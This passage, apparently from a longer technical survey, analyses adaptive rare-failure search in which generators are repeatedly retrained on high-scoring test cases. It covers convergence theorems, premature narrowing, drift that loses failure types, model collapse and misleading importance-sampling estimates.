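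Let Aₜ be the average of e^S over the generator's samples in round t, Vₜ the variance of e^S, and S* the highest possible score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

Aₜ₊₁ ≥ Aₜ + [(K − 1)/K] · Vₜ/e^S*.

The proof is mostly algebra. The gain in a round comes from the squared differences in e^S between pairs of cases in the same batch, and the average squared difference between two random cases is twice the variance. The lemma assumes that scores have an upper limit, S*, and that the first generator gives some probability to cases with scores arbitrarily close to it. Under these assumptions, the average of e^S rises to e^S* and its variance falls to zero.

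The variance term also explains why a search can fail to start. If every case in the sample has the same score, selecting the highest-scoring ones gives the generator nothing to learn from. This happens with the templated mathematics questions until the first wrong answer appears, because every vote is correct.

### Approaching the failure distribution

The main theorem is that the generator converges over successive rounds to the starting distribution restricted to cases with the top score and rescaled to sum to one. Convergence here means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this limit to the generator falls to zero.

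As in the ideal loop, the limit is the failure distribution only if the tester caps the score at the failure level γ, so that all failures share the top score. Ferbach and colleagues used a similar cap in a test with eight clusters of points. They gave higher scores to points closer to the centre of one cluster, but the same score to all points within a distance of 1 from that centre, so that the generator wouldn't collapse to a single point.

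The proof relies on the fact that H(x) depends on x only through its score. Two failures with the same capped score get the same factor in every round, so the ratio between them never changes. In the invented autopilot, left errors would still cause four times as many crashes as right errors after any number of rounds. The only thing left to prove is that the generator's failure rate approaches 100%, and in this setting the divergence is simply

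D(p*‖qₜ) = −ln(failure rate of the generator).

A failure rate of 50% corresponds to a divergence of 0.69, and a failure rate of 99% to a divergence of 0.01. This equation does not hold when the fits are imperfect. For example, the left-only generator has a failure rate of 100% but an infinite divergence.

The theorem itself gives no speed, but the case of unlimited K is easy to calculate. After t rounds,

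qₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(t·S(x)).

With an unlimited batch size K, each round multiplies the odds of drawing a top-scoring sample by e^gap, where the gap is the difference between the top score and the rest. Suppose one case in a million scores 1 and all others score 0. The odds start at 10⁻⁶ and grow by a factor of 2.72 per round, so they become even after ln(10⁶) = 13.8 rounds, or 14 whole rounds. If the gap were 5 instead of 1, this would take three rounds. Smaller batches are slower. With a gap of 1, K = 4 takes 22 rounds and K = 2 takes 36.

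| Round (K unlimited, gap 1) | Share of samples in the top level | Average of e^S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1.000002 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 1.0003 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.04 |
| 14 | 55% | 1.94 |
| 18 | 98.5% | 2.69 |

Over ten rounds, the average barely changes, although the top level becomes more than 20,000 times as common. A tester who stopped the search because the average wasn't improving would stop too early.

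Ferbach and colleagues also connect retraining to reinforcement learning. With unlimited K, t rounds of retraining produce the same distribution as maximising the average score minus a penalty, which is the divergence from the starting model multiplied by 1/t. For fourteen rounds, that multiplier is about 0.07. More rounds act like a weaker penalty, so the search moves further from ordinary test cases.

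### The price of the assumptions

The theorem requires the top level to have a positive probability at the start. If only a single point in a continuous space has the highest score, the probability of sampling it is zero, so there is no restricted distribution for the generator to converge to. The average score would still rise, but the generator would keep narrowing around that point. Capping the score avoids this problem whenever the failure probability is above zero.

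The assumption of unlimited samples is much harder to drop. In the one-in-a-million example, a sample of 10,000 cases has only a 1% chance of containing a top-level case. The other 99% of the time, all the scores are equal, so the winners are a random selection and the 14 rounds of improvement don't start. A score with many levels between safe and failing helps because the search can move up one level at a time. But each level must be common enough to appear in the sample, and the theorem gives no minimum sample size.

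The theorem also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution and that training finds the best fit. An exponential generator can represent only exponential distributions, and retraining it without weights increased its average every round, even with a capped threshold.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the predictions on a flow-based image generator trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round it produced 50,000 images, of which the K-choice rule kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. In a second test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This score doesn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal. The shares of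 different failure types could also grow more unequal in an uncapped search if one type tends to score slightly higher.

### Mixing in reference data

A common safeguard is to add fresh reference data to the winners in each round. Let c be the share of the training data that consists of winners, with the rest drawn from p₀. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^S stays above its starting value by at least

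c(1 − c)² · [(K − 1)/K] · V₀/e^S*.

They also prove that if c is below 1/K, the generator stays close to p₀, with no case ever becoming more than (1 − c)/(1 − cK) times as likely as it was at the start.

That stability is useful when the model should stay realistic, but it can keep a search from finding rare failures. With K = 4 and c = 0.2, no case can become more than four times as likely, so a one-in-a-million failure can reach a probability of at most four in a million.

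Larger shares of winners allow the search to work, and the transition is sudden. With unlimited K, a rare top level grows by a factor of c·e^gap per round, so it takes off only if c exceeds e^(−gap). For a gap of 1, that means more than 37% winners:

| Share of winners in the training data | Final share of samples in the top level |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0.0007% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the image experiment, training on a mixture of one third winners and two thirds real photographs kept the ten classes about equally common, while the average score rose and then levelled off. Mixing in fresh data is unlikely to protect rare failure types in the same way. A failure with probability 10⁻⁶ appears on average 0.01 times in ten thousand fresh cases from p₀, so the fresh data keeps the generator near ordinary cases but doesn't correct the balance between types of failure.

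### Reaching one failure

Far weaker assumptions are enough to guarantee reaching at least one failure. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026) studies drug discovery, where a generative model proposes molecules, a program scores them, and the model retrains on the best. With test cases in place of molecules, the generator proposes M cases in each round. The tester scores them, adds them to a pool of the N best cases so far, and keeps only the best N. The generator then retrains on the pool.

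The convergence proof relies on two assumptions. The first, called elitism, is that the pool always keeps the best cases found so far. The second is that in every round, whatever the generator has learned, every possible case has at least some fixed probability α > 0 of being the next proposal. The number of possible cases must therefore be finite. The second assumption holds if, for example, the tester draws a fixed share of proposals uniformly at random.

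The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Pick any one case that fails.
2. Each proposal hits this case with probability at least α, so all M proposals in a round miss it with probability at most (1 − α)^M.
3. The chance of success in a round is therefore at least β = 1 − (1 − α)^M, however badly the generator has learned.
4. Elitism keeps a failure in the pool once the search has found it, so the chance of having none after T rounds is at most (1 − β)^T.

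This chance shrinks to zero, so the search succeeds with probability 1, after at most 1/β rounds on average.

The guarantee is valid but very weak. The probabilities of all cases sum to one, so α can't be larger than one divided by the number of cases. With 10¹² possible cases and M = 1,000, β is at most about 10⁻⁹, so the bound allows at least about a billion rounds, or 10¹² runs, which is no better than random testing. α reaches its maximum only if the generator proposes every case equally often, so the bound is best for a generator that has learned nothing. If the tester samples a tenth of the proposals uniformly and lets the generator choose the rest, the bound allows ten times as many rounds.

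(The proof counts only one failing case. If a million of the 10¹² cases fail, the same argument gives about 1,000 rounds, which again matches random testing.)

### One level at a time

Fackeldey and Schütte get a more useful bound by splitting the search into score levels. Let qₖ be the lowest probability, over all pools and histories the search could have, that a proposal beats level k when the best case so far is at level k. At least one of M proposals then beats it with probability

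pₖ = 1 − (1 − qₖ)^M.

The search stays at level k for at most 1/pₖ rounds on average. It never moves down, so the expected number of rounds to reach a failure is at most the sum of 1/pₖ over all levels below failure.

This bound does depend on how well the generator learns. Suppose there are six levels, each reached by a tenth as many ordinary cases as the one before, and M = 1,000. If the generator adapts well enough at every level that a tenth of its proposals beat the current level, each wait is about one round and the total is about six, as in the ideal loop. If it never learns, qₖ falls from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ and the bound is about 1,115 rounds, about 1,000 of them at the last level.

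But nobody knows qₖ for a neural network, because it is a minimum over everything the network might have learned. The assumptions guarantee only that qₖ is at least α times the number of better cases, and that value gives the same bound as for a generator that never learns. So the theorem shows how much time good learning would save, but not whether a particular generator learns well.

The same formula shows that large batches require more runs. If each proposal has a 1% chance of beating the current level, proposing one case at a time takes 100 runs on average. Batches of 100 take an average of 1.58 rounds, or 158 runs, because the search often finds an improvement early in a batch but still runs the rest. Fackeldey and Schütte conclude that M = 1 uses the fewest evaluations. For a neural generator, this would mean retraining after every run, which only makes sense if a run takes much more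 computation than the training.

A pool with one failure satisfies the conclusions of all these theorems. They don't guarantee that the generator will produce failures regularly, or that the pool will contain more than one type of failure.

### How much old data to keep

Retraining on old pools as well as the current one gives the generator more examples, but the old examples are worse. Fackeldey and Schütte analyse a generator that trains on the last m pools. If adding one more old pool never lowers the chance of proposing an improvement, then more memory never makes their bound worse. They illustrate this with an invented hard level at which 100 proposals per round have a 0.1% chance each without learning and a 1% chance each after full learning:

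| Pools in memory | Expected rounds at the hard level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 |

Even under this favourable assumption, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few pools.

The assumption fails in their own experiment. The task is OneMax, in which each case is a string of 40 binary digits and the score is the number of ones. For each position in the string, the generator sets the probability of a one to the average frequency of ones there in the pools it remembers. With 40 proposals per round and a pool of 20, the average search took 9.3 rounds with one pool in memory, 18.1 with five and 69.2 with all past pools. Older pools contain fewer ones, so including them in the average makes the generator less likely to produce ones. Uniform random proposals stalled at about 30 ones and never found the string of 40 ones.

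The experiment also shows that the simple bound can be far from real performance. There are about 1.1 × 10¹² strings, so 1/β is at least 27 billion rounds, but the search took nine. OneMax is an easy problem, though, because each digit contributes to the score separately and the generator has exactly the right form to learn this.

Keeping some old data did help when single pools were unreliable. A second test used strings of 20 digits, a smaller pool of six cases, and random noise with a standard deviation of 4 added to every score. The search took 61.2 rounds with one pool in memory, 41.7 with five and 195.8 with all of them. Averaging a few pools cancelled some of the noise, but averaging all of them made the generator improve too slowly.

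At a given level, adding a pool has been proved to shorten the expected wait if it raises the chance of an improvement, and to lengthen the wait if it lowers that chance. The search should therefore stop adding pools once another would lower the chance. The best number of pools can differ between levels, so a search that adjusts the number at each level has a bound at least as good as one that keeps it fixed.

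Old data may slow DiFS less than the OneMax result suggests, even though DiFS trains on cases from every round. DiFS drops cases that fall behind the threshold, and its network takes robustness as an input, so it can learn from old near misses without lowering the quality of the failures the tester requests. A language model retrained on unlabelled prompts lacks these protections, so a short memory is the safer starting point there. The memory theorems cover only the time to a first success, so older samples may still be worth keeping to preserve the variety of failures.

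### Freezing on a single answer

The classical cross-entropy method does not carry a pool of samples from round to round. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002) proved that, under mild conditions, the estimation version reaches the failure level in a finite number of rounds with probability 1. They also proved that the fitted parameters approach the best ones in the chosen family of distributions as the number of samples grows. The best member of a rigid family may still be a poor generator, like the exponential one that produced failures in only 39% of its samples.

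The classical theorems for the optimisation version cover problems with a finite number of possible solutions. *On the convergence of the cross-entropy method* (Margolin, 2005) proved convergence in the limit for some modified versions. *Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (Costa, Jones and Kroese, 2007) proved that a popular version converges and that its probability of finding the best solution can be made arbitrarily close to 1. *Asymptotic Properties of a Generalized Cross Entropy Optimization Algorithm* (Wu and Kolonko, 2014) extended these results to a broader class of algorithms and showed what can go wrong.

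Their generator writes strings one symbol at a time, with a separate table of probabilities for each position. After each round, it updates the table with smoothing:

new probability = (1 − a) · old probability + a · frequency among the elites.

A smaller *a* means slower change. Wu and Kolonko prove that if *a* stays constant, the search freezes after a finite number of rounds and produces the same string forever. If there is only one best string, there is a positive chance that the search freezes on a different one. Some searches never find the best string, so the average time to find it is infinite.

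A symbol that the best string needs can disappear by bad luck. If it is missing from the elites, its probability falls by a factor of 1 − a, which makes it less likely to appear in the next round, and so on. Suppose it starts with probability u and each round draws N cases. The chance that it never appears in any sample is approximately

e^(−N·u/a).

With N = 1,000 and u = 0.001, the first sample contains the symbol once on average. The later samples matter too:

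| Weight of the new elites, a | Chance that the symbol never appears |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% |

The real chance of losing it is higher because the symbol may appear only in strings that score too low to become elites. The formula agrees with the theorem that the probability of finding the best string approaches 1 if either N grows or a shrinks. It also shows the risk in the usual advice to give new parameters 40% to 90% of the weight, which speeds up the search but makes early losses more likely. A neural generator has no such table, but training it hard on a small set of elites can have a similar effect. (A Gaussian generator can stall too, if its spread shrinks faster than its centre moves.)

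If a falls over time, the search can avoid freezing. Wu and Kolonko settle a question left open by Costa and colleagues by constructing a schedule under which the probabilities still converge but the search finds the best string with probability 1. The schedule makes occasional full-sized updates separated by very long stretches of tiny ones. In one version, for strings of ten symbols and full updates of a = 0.5, the first stretch lasts about a thousand rounds and the second about a million. Even with this schedule, they could not prove that the generator settles on the best string, only that it produces it at some point.

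Larger samples are a more practical remedy. On a test problem called LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero, they prove that constant smoothing finds the best string within L rounds with high probability, where L is the string's length, if the sample size grows slightly faster than L². For 100 digits, that suggests somewhat more than 10,000 samples per round and about a million in total, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings. The proof also needs a small elite fraction, below about 3.5% when a = 0.5. The guarantee holds only in the limit as strings get longer, so it doesn't give a probability of success for any particular length.

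### Error bounds for a finite sample

Most of these results describe what happens with unlimited samples or unlimited rounds. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) bounds the error of a failure-probability estimate from a finite sample. Its method uses a neural network to predict the score of each case in place of a slow simulation, and uses these predictions to fit a generator made of several simple distributions. Only a small number of selected cases go through the simulation.

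Their bound has two parts. One is the error from cases that the stand-in classifies wrongly as safe or failing, and the other comes from drawing only N samples. If the stand-in makes no mistakes, only the second part remains, and the average error as a fraction of p is at most

√(χ²/N), where χ² = Σ p*(x)²/q(x) − 1.

The quantity χ² measures how badly the generator q covers the failure distribution. For the invented autopilot, a sample of 1,000 gives these bounds:

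| Generator | χ² | Bound on the relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% left errors, 25% right errors | 1.72 | 4% |
| 50% left errors, 0.01% right errors | 400 | 63% |
| Reference distribution | 9,999 | 316% |
| 50% left errors, no right errors | infinite | none |

The first value matches the standard error of the earlier importance-sampling example. In the last row, the bound correctly gives no guarantee, but calculating χ² requires p*, which the tester doesn't have.

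Gao and Karniadakis say that this result is an error bound for a fixed generator and doesn't guarantee that the adaptive search converges. A separate theorem of theirs, about a single retraining step, bounds the difference between the generator fitted with predicted scores and the one fitted with true scores. The bound is proportional to the prediction error on the current generator's samples, so the stand-in only has to be accurate on those samples.

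The bound is inversely proportional to the probability, under p₀, of the region that the step targets, so it is large when failures are rare. In the last rounds this region is nearly the set of failures. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the bound multiplies the prediction error by about a million, which makes it useless unless the predictions are almost perfect. The theorem also assumes that similar targets lead to similar fitted generators. Gao and Karniadakis leave the analysis of several rounds with finite samples open.

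In practice the method did far better than the one-step bound suggests. On a two-dimensional problem with four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶, the average estimate over 50 runs was 1.24 × 10⁻⁶. Each run used about 190 real simulations, compared with 11,000 for the same search without a stand-in for the simulator. A version that picked its simulations at random underestimated the probability by more than a third. However, the researchers gave the generator four components because they knew there were four failure regions, which a tester looking for unknown failures wouldn't know.

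### Which assumptions real generators meet

The theorems rest on a handful of assumptions, and a neural generator trained on a few thousand samples meets only some of them.

| Assumption | Diffusion model testing a simulated controller | Language model writing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The tester keeps the best cases | yes, by saving them | yes, by saving them |
| Failures have a positive starting probability | yes, if p is above zero | yes, unless the sampler cuts off unlikely words |
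| The same case always gets the same score | usually | no, if the system under test picks its words at random |
| Every case keeps a useful minimum probability | no | no |
| Samples are unlimited | no | no |
| The fit is exact | no | no |

The minimum probability can be extremely small. A language model gives every possible token some probability, but the probability of a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a failing prompt of 20 tokens averages 1% per token, its total probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. For a diffusion model, the test cases are continuous. Even if each of the F-16's 1,200 sensor errors were rounded to one of ten values, there would be 10¹²⁰⁰ cases, and the bound on the number of rounds would be meaningless.

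A tester can get a better guarantee by drawing a tenth of the cases in each round from p₀. Each run then fails with probability at least p/10, whatever the generator does. By Fackeldey and Schütte's argument, the search finds a failure within about 10/p runs on average, or ten million runs for p = 10⁻⁶. Random testing needs a tenth as many. Drawing some cases from p₀ therefore protects against a generator that gets stuck and uses only a small share of the runs, but the resulting guarantee is not a reason to train a generator.

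The assumptions about samples and fitting matter most for the mix of failures, and saving cases or adding random ones doesn't remove those assumptions. The DiFS generator learned from 10,000 runs per round, and some of the driving models from only 256. None of the theorems above covers several rounds of gradient descent on samples of these sizes, with or without importance weights.

Greenberg and colleagues note that the cross-entropy method can learn about a whole region from a small sample when the test cases have a natural structure, such as a range of rainfall. A few crashes in heavy rain suggest where to look for others. This is much harder when there is no meaningful distance between cases. Sensor errors have a natural structure, since a slightly different error usually has a slightly different effect. For prompts, the generator has to rely on whatever similarities it learned from ordinary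 text, and two prompts that look alike may have very different chances of causing a failure.

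## How the search narrows too early and loses failure types

Retraining on the highest-scoring samples can make failures rarer. In the simplest example, each test case is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the number itself, and the system fails at 4 or above, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The generator is also a Gaussian, and in each round the tester draws unlimited samples from it and refits it to the top 10%, without importance weights.

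The top tenth of a standard Gaussian starts at 1.28. The cases above that point have a mean of 1.755 and a standard deviation of 0.41, and so does the Gaussian refitted to them. The failure threshold was 4 standard deviations above the mean before the refit and is 5.5 above it afterward. One round of training on the most dangerous cases has therefore cut the probability of a failure to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, less than a thousandth of its original value.

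The elites themselves are fine. Failures are ten times as common among them as in the reference distribution. But most elites lie just above the threshold, with a long thin tail of higher scores, and a Gaussian with the same mean and spread is symmetric, so the fit cuts that tail off. (The exponential generator of Botev and colleagues had the opposite fault. Its tail was too long, and unweighted retraining overshot.)

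Later rounds repeat the error on a smaller scale. For an elite fraction ρ, let z be the number of spreads above the mean where the top ρ share begins, and let φ be the density of the standard Gaussian. With

λ = φ(z)/ρ and c = 1 + zλ − λ²,

each round raises the mean by λ spreads and multiplies the variance by c. Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf, in *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*, studied repeated refitting of this kind. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SN-EDA*, state the formulas above and add up the shrinking steps. The total distance the mean can ever travel is

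λ/(1 − √c),

which for ρ = 0.1 is 1.755/(1 − 0.411), or 2.98. More rounds don't help. The tester sees thresholds of 1.28, 2.28, 2.69 and 2.86, and might conclude that the system can't get much closer to failure.

*Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) gives a similar condition for searches that follow the slope of the score. If the variance shrinks so fast that its sum over all rounds is finite, the mean can stall short of the optimum. The theorem does not cover selection by rank. The Gaussian example still stalls for much the same reason, but the relevant finite sum is of the spreads instead of the variances.

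Importance weights change the outcome from the second round on:

| Round | Unweighted: mean, spread | Unweighted: failure rate | Weighted: mean, spread | Weighted: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0, 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1.76, 0.41 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.76, 0.41 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.48, 0.17 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.63, 0.31 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 2.77, 0.07 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 3.31, 0.26 | 0.4% |
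| 4 | 2.90, 0.03 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 3.89, 0.23 | 32% |
| 5 | 2.95, 0.01 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 4.23, 0.22 | 85% |

The first round is the same in both columns because all the weights equal 1. In the second round, the weighted fit targets the reference distribution above 2.28, which has a much longer tail than the narrow generator's own top tenth. The weighted search reaches the failure level in five rounds, the same number the ideal loop would need.

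With a finite sample, the escape is less certain. Once the generator's spread is below 0.71, the importance weights have infinite variance because they grow too quickly in the tail. With 1,000 samples in the second round, the largest sample is typically around 3.1, and about 9% of the cases the weighted fit should cover lie beyond it. The fitted mean and spread are therefore usually too small, and the next round starts from those values. A tester can avoid this by holding the spread at 1 and moving only the mean.

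A neural generator can learn a lopsided distribution, so it doesn't have to stall like this, but it can still lose failure types for several unrelated reasons.

### Failures the generator cannot represent

Suppose the system fails at both ends of the line, so the score is the distance from zero. At first, a single Gaussian refitted to the farthest tenth of its samples covers both ends. It stays centred near zero and its spread grows to 2.1, but most of its samples fall in the safe middle.

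That balance is unstable. If the mean is slightly off centre, more of the elites come from one end, and an unweighted refit roughly doubles the offset, measured in spreads. With 100 elites, chance alone puts the first fit off by about 0.1 spreads. Two rounds later the offset is about 0.44, and seven of every eight elites come from the same end. In a search that needs many rounds, the generator ends up on one side, and which side depends largely on chance in the first round.

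A generator made of two Gaussians could represent both ends, but the two-Gaussian generator used for comparison in the DiFS study covered less than half of the pendulum's failures.

### Random drift between equal types

A generator that can represent every failure type may still lose one by chance. Suppose two types have exactly the same scores and each makes up half of the generator's output. Among ten elites, the split might be six to four. An unweighted refit makes 60–40 the new starting point. The split has no tendency to return to 50–50, so it keeps changing at random with each refit until one type is gone.

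Biologists call this genetic drift. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) uses the term for searches that repeatedly refit a distribution to their best samples. Such searches sometimes succeed despite drift, but it can also badly damage their performance. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2019) proves that the average time until one of two equal options disappears is proportional to the number of selected samples. For a large enough number n of elites, the standard approximation from population genetics is

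2n · ln 2 ≈ 1.4n rounds.

Drift takes about 14 rounds to eliminate one of two equal failure types with ten elites, 139 rounds with a hundred, and nearly 1,400 with a thousand. Most searches stop within about ten rounds, so drift is a danger with ten elites but hardly matters with thousands. The self-driving models at the four-way intersection fall in between. They gained about 26 elites per round, which gives 36 rounds if the network trains only on new elites, and the model for the north road trained for 30.

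Rare types disappear much sooner. What matters is how many elites of that type a round is expected to contain. If the fit is exact and selection ignores the type, these are the chances of losing it within six rounds:

| Expected elites of the type per round | Chance of losing it within six rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.5% |

A type that causes 1% of failures therefore probably won't survive six rounds with 100 elites. With 2,000 elites it almost certainly will.

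*Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2023) proves a guarantee for r equally scored options. Over T rounds with n elites each, the chance that a given option's share ever strays from its starting value by half or more is at most

2 · exp(−n/(12Tr + 4r/3)).

For ten types and ten rounds, using about 4,500 elites per round reduces this to 5%. The bound is cautious, so fewer would probably be enough, but some of the searches described so far used only a few dozen.

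### Isolated failures

The search finds failures by following near misses, so it cannot approach a failure type that has no near misses. Suppose a failure type has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the cases around it score no better than ordinary ones. A first batch of 10,000 samples contains 0.01 such failures on average, so the first round misses the type 99 times in 100. The generator then moves towards the near misses of other failure types and becomes even less likely to propose this one. Even if the tester used all 60,000 runs from six rounds on random testing instead, the chance of finding the type would be only about 6%.

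Many failure types are only partly isolated. Suppose the failing cases have a probability of 10⁻⁶ but are surrounded by near misses with a combined probability of 10⁻⁴, all of which score high enough to survive the early rounds. The first batch then contains one of these near misses on average, and contains none with probability 37%. If one does appear and the generator learns it, each ideal round makes the near misses and failures ten times as common. The chance of finding a type therefore depends much more on the probability of its near misses than on the probability of the failure itself.

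Drift makes isolation worse. The extreme case is a problem called Needle, in which one string of binary digits scores well and all the others share the same lower score. Until the search happens to find that string, selection is random and the generator's probabilities drift. According to a survey, *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018), avoiding this drift takes a sample size that grows exponentially with the length of the string.

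### Models retrained on their own output

A related problem is model collapse, in which generative models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Results about collapse are relevant because a failure search also trains a model on its own output, but most of them assume that the output isn't selected by score.

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) estimate the chance that a rare type will disappear, without running the whole chain of retraining. In their main setting, each new model trains on 128 examples, some fresh and some from the previous model, and the rare type starts at 5%. Exact probability formulas give the number of rare examples in the next training set, and separate single-round fits show how often a model trained on a given number of rare examples generates the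 type. Chaining the two gives the chance that, after six rounds, the model produces typical examples of the rare type less than half as often as it should.

For nine of the ten kinds of simple model tested, the forecasts differed from the results of full chains of retraining by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard diffusion sampler, the average error was 16.4 points, because that model's behaviour changed from round to round and measurements from single fits no longer applied.

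A tester could forecast the loss of failure types in a similar way by fitting the generator once to each of several mixtures of types and measuring the mixture it then produces. The tester would also have to measure how often each type's cases beat the threshold, because that affects the type's share of the elites. The threshold rises every round, so the tester would have to repeat the measurements at each level, which may take as much work as running the search several times.

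In the image experiment, counting images by classifier label hid a loss of typical bags. After six rounds of retraining with added noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had pushed other images over the classifier's boundary and scattered the real bags. A tester who counts failures under a broad label such as "left-side collision" could miss a similar loss. Density and coverage metrics detect it better, but they require a set of genuine failures.

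The usual protection against collapse is fresh data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, work out how much is enough when the model is a Gaussian and trains on everything collected so far, without knowing which samples are real. Each round's new real samples make up some fraction of the whole dataset at that point. The model converges to the true distribution exactly when these fractions add up to infinity over all rounds. Any fixed share of real data among the new samples satisfies this, however small. So does a share that shrinks slowly, such as 1/ln t in round t.

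Convergence can be very slow, though. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean shrinks at the best possible rate. Above half, the error shrinks more slowly as the generated share rises. The setup implies that with 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds.

Selection removes most of this protection. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 of every 10,000 cases from the reference distribution, and the elite fraction is 10%. In the second round, only cases in the top 1% of the reference distribution become elites, so about 10 of the 1,000 fresh cases are kept. The expected number falls to one in the third round and 0.001 by the sixth. Because the amount of fresh data among the elites falls tenfold per round, its total over all rounds is finite. Turgeman and Tirer's proof doesn't cover selected data, but by their criterion this total would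 be too small to correct the generator. Ordinary retraining can draw on real examples of every type, but a failure search has no such supply of the failures it is looking for.

Diffusion models have an additional source of drift. Developers usually stop removing noise just before the end because the last steps are numerically unstable, so a little noise stays in every sample. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that this noise alone makes retraining drift, even if the network learns perfectly. If a share α of each training set is fresh and sampling stops at noise time t₀, the models converge to a mixture. A share α(1 − α)ᵏ of the mixture is the true distribution with this noise added k + 1 times, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Fine detail disappears first, and separate clusters eventually merge.

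This effect is probably small in a short search. For example, by Khelifa and colleagues' formula, two equal clusters centred at −1 and 1 with a spread of 0.5 stay distinct as long as the number of rounds times t₀ is below ln(1.75), or about 0.56. With t₀ = 0.01, that allows 55 rounds, and few searches run that long. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that shrinking t₀ towards zero over the rounds removes the accumulated drift. Selection should help a little too, because a failure that noise has turned into a safe case scores low and drops out. But selection can't separate two failure types that have blurred together if the cases in between also fail.

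### Estimates that settle on the wrong value

Losing a failure type does the most damage when the tester wants to estimate the failure probability. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove that the estimate can then be badly wrong yet look precise. Their theorem assumes a test case drawn from a standard Gaussian, which fails if it is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester knows only about the failures at or above γ and samples from a Gaussian centred on γ.

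With γ = 4 and k = 1, the true failure probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, and each end contributes half of it. Ten thousand samples give an estimate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a calculated standard error of 2%. The estimate is about half the true value, but the standard error doesn't reveal this.

Importance sampling is still correct on average because the sampling distribution can reach the lower failures, but it does so only about once in 10¹⁵ samples. Such a sample has an importance weight of at least 26 billion, which would make up for all the estimates that were too low. In any realistic number of runs, no such sample appears. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains this at greater length and stresses that the computed error stays small because every sample lands near the one region the tester knows about.

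The estimate is even less accurate if the search misses the more common type of failure. With k = 0.9, the lower failures begin at −3.6 and the true probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate is still 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is now six times too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues observed the same thing in experiments. Their first test problem has two separate failure regions and failure probabilities that fall below 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, even though its calculated relative error was mostly under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method with two Gaussians did well, but the researchers already knew there were two regions. In a second test, where a self-driving car follows another vehicle, the true probability is unknown. The single Gaussian and multilevel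 splitting again gave steady estimates. The researchers suspect both were too low, because a generator with 64 Gaussians and a version of their own method gave higher estimates.

Circuit engineers have reported similar cases, which they call false convergence. In *HOLMES*, Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate how often random manufacturing variation makes a memory circuit too slow. Each test case consists of 108 to 1,152 numbers, depending on circuit size. Failures are common enough, at 0.3% to 3.6%, for random simulation to provide a reference value. The methods in the comparison look for the region where failures are most likely, then apply importance sampling around it. They stop when the last few estimates agree.

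| Method, size of test case | Estimate | Reference value | Simulations | Expected error of random testing with as many simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 756 numbers | 0.0011% | 0.879% | 19,183 | 8% |
| MNIS, 864 numbers | 0.556% | 0.736% | 9,800 | 12% |
| HOLMES, 864 numbers | 0.735% | 0.736% | 5,600 | 16% |

OPT's final probability estimate was nearly 800 times too low and MNIS's was 24.5% too low, though both methods had met the stopping rule. In each case, random testing with the same number of simulations would have been more accurate. The rule compares each estimate with earlier ones, so a method can easily pass while it keeps sampling the wrong place. OPT's estimate of about 10⁻²¹² on the largest circuit is obviously wrong, but the estimate for 756 numbers is more likely to mislead people because it looks plausible.

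Xing and colleagues' own method, HOLMES, stayed within 5.9% of the reference on all five circuits. It uses a classifier that needs no retraining to predict which cases will fail, centres its sampling distribution on the best candidates, and draws some samples from the reference distribution. That share grows when the sampling distribution yields few failures. Without this adjustment, the error on the smallest circuit rose from 0.3% to 41%. The 0.1% error in the table is partly luck, because HOLMES varied by about 3% between repeated runs, and the reference value comes from about 450 failures, so its own standard error is nearly 5%. HOLMES also assumes a single dominant failure region, so it doesn't protect against the two-sided problem in Arief and colleagues' theorem.

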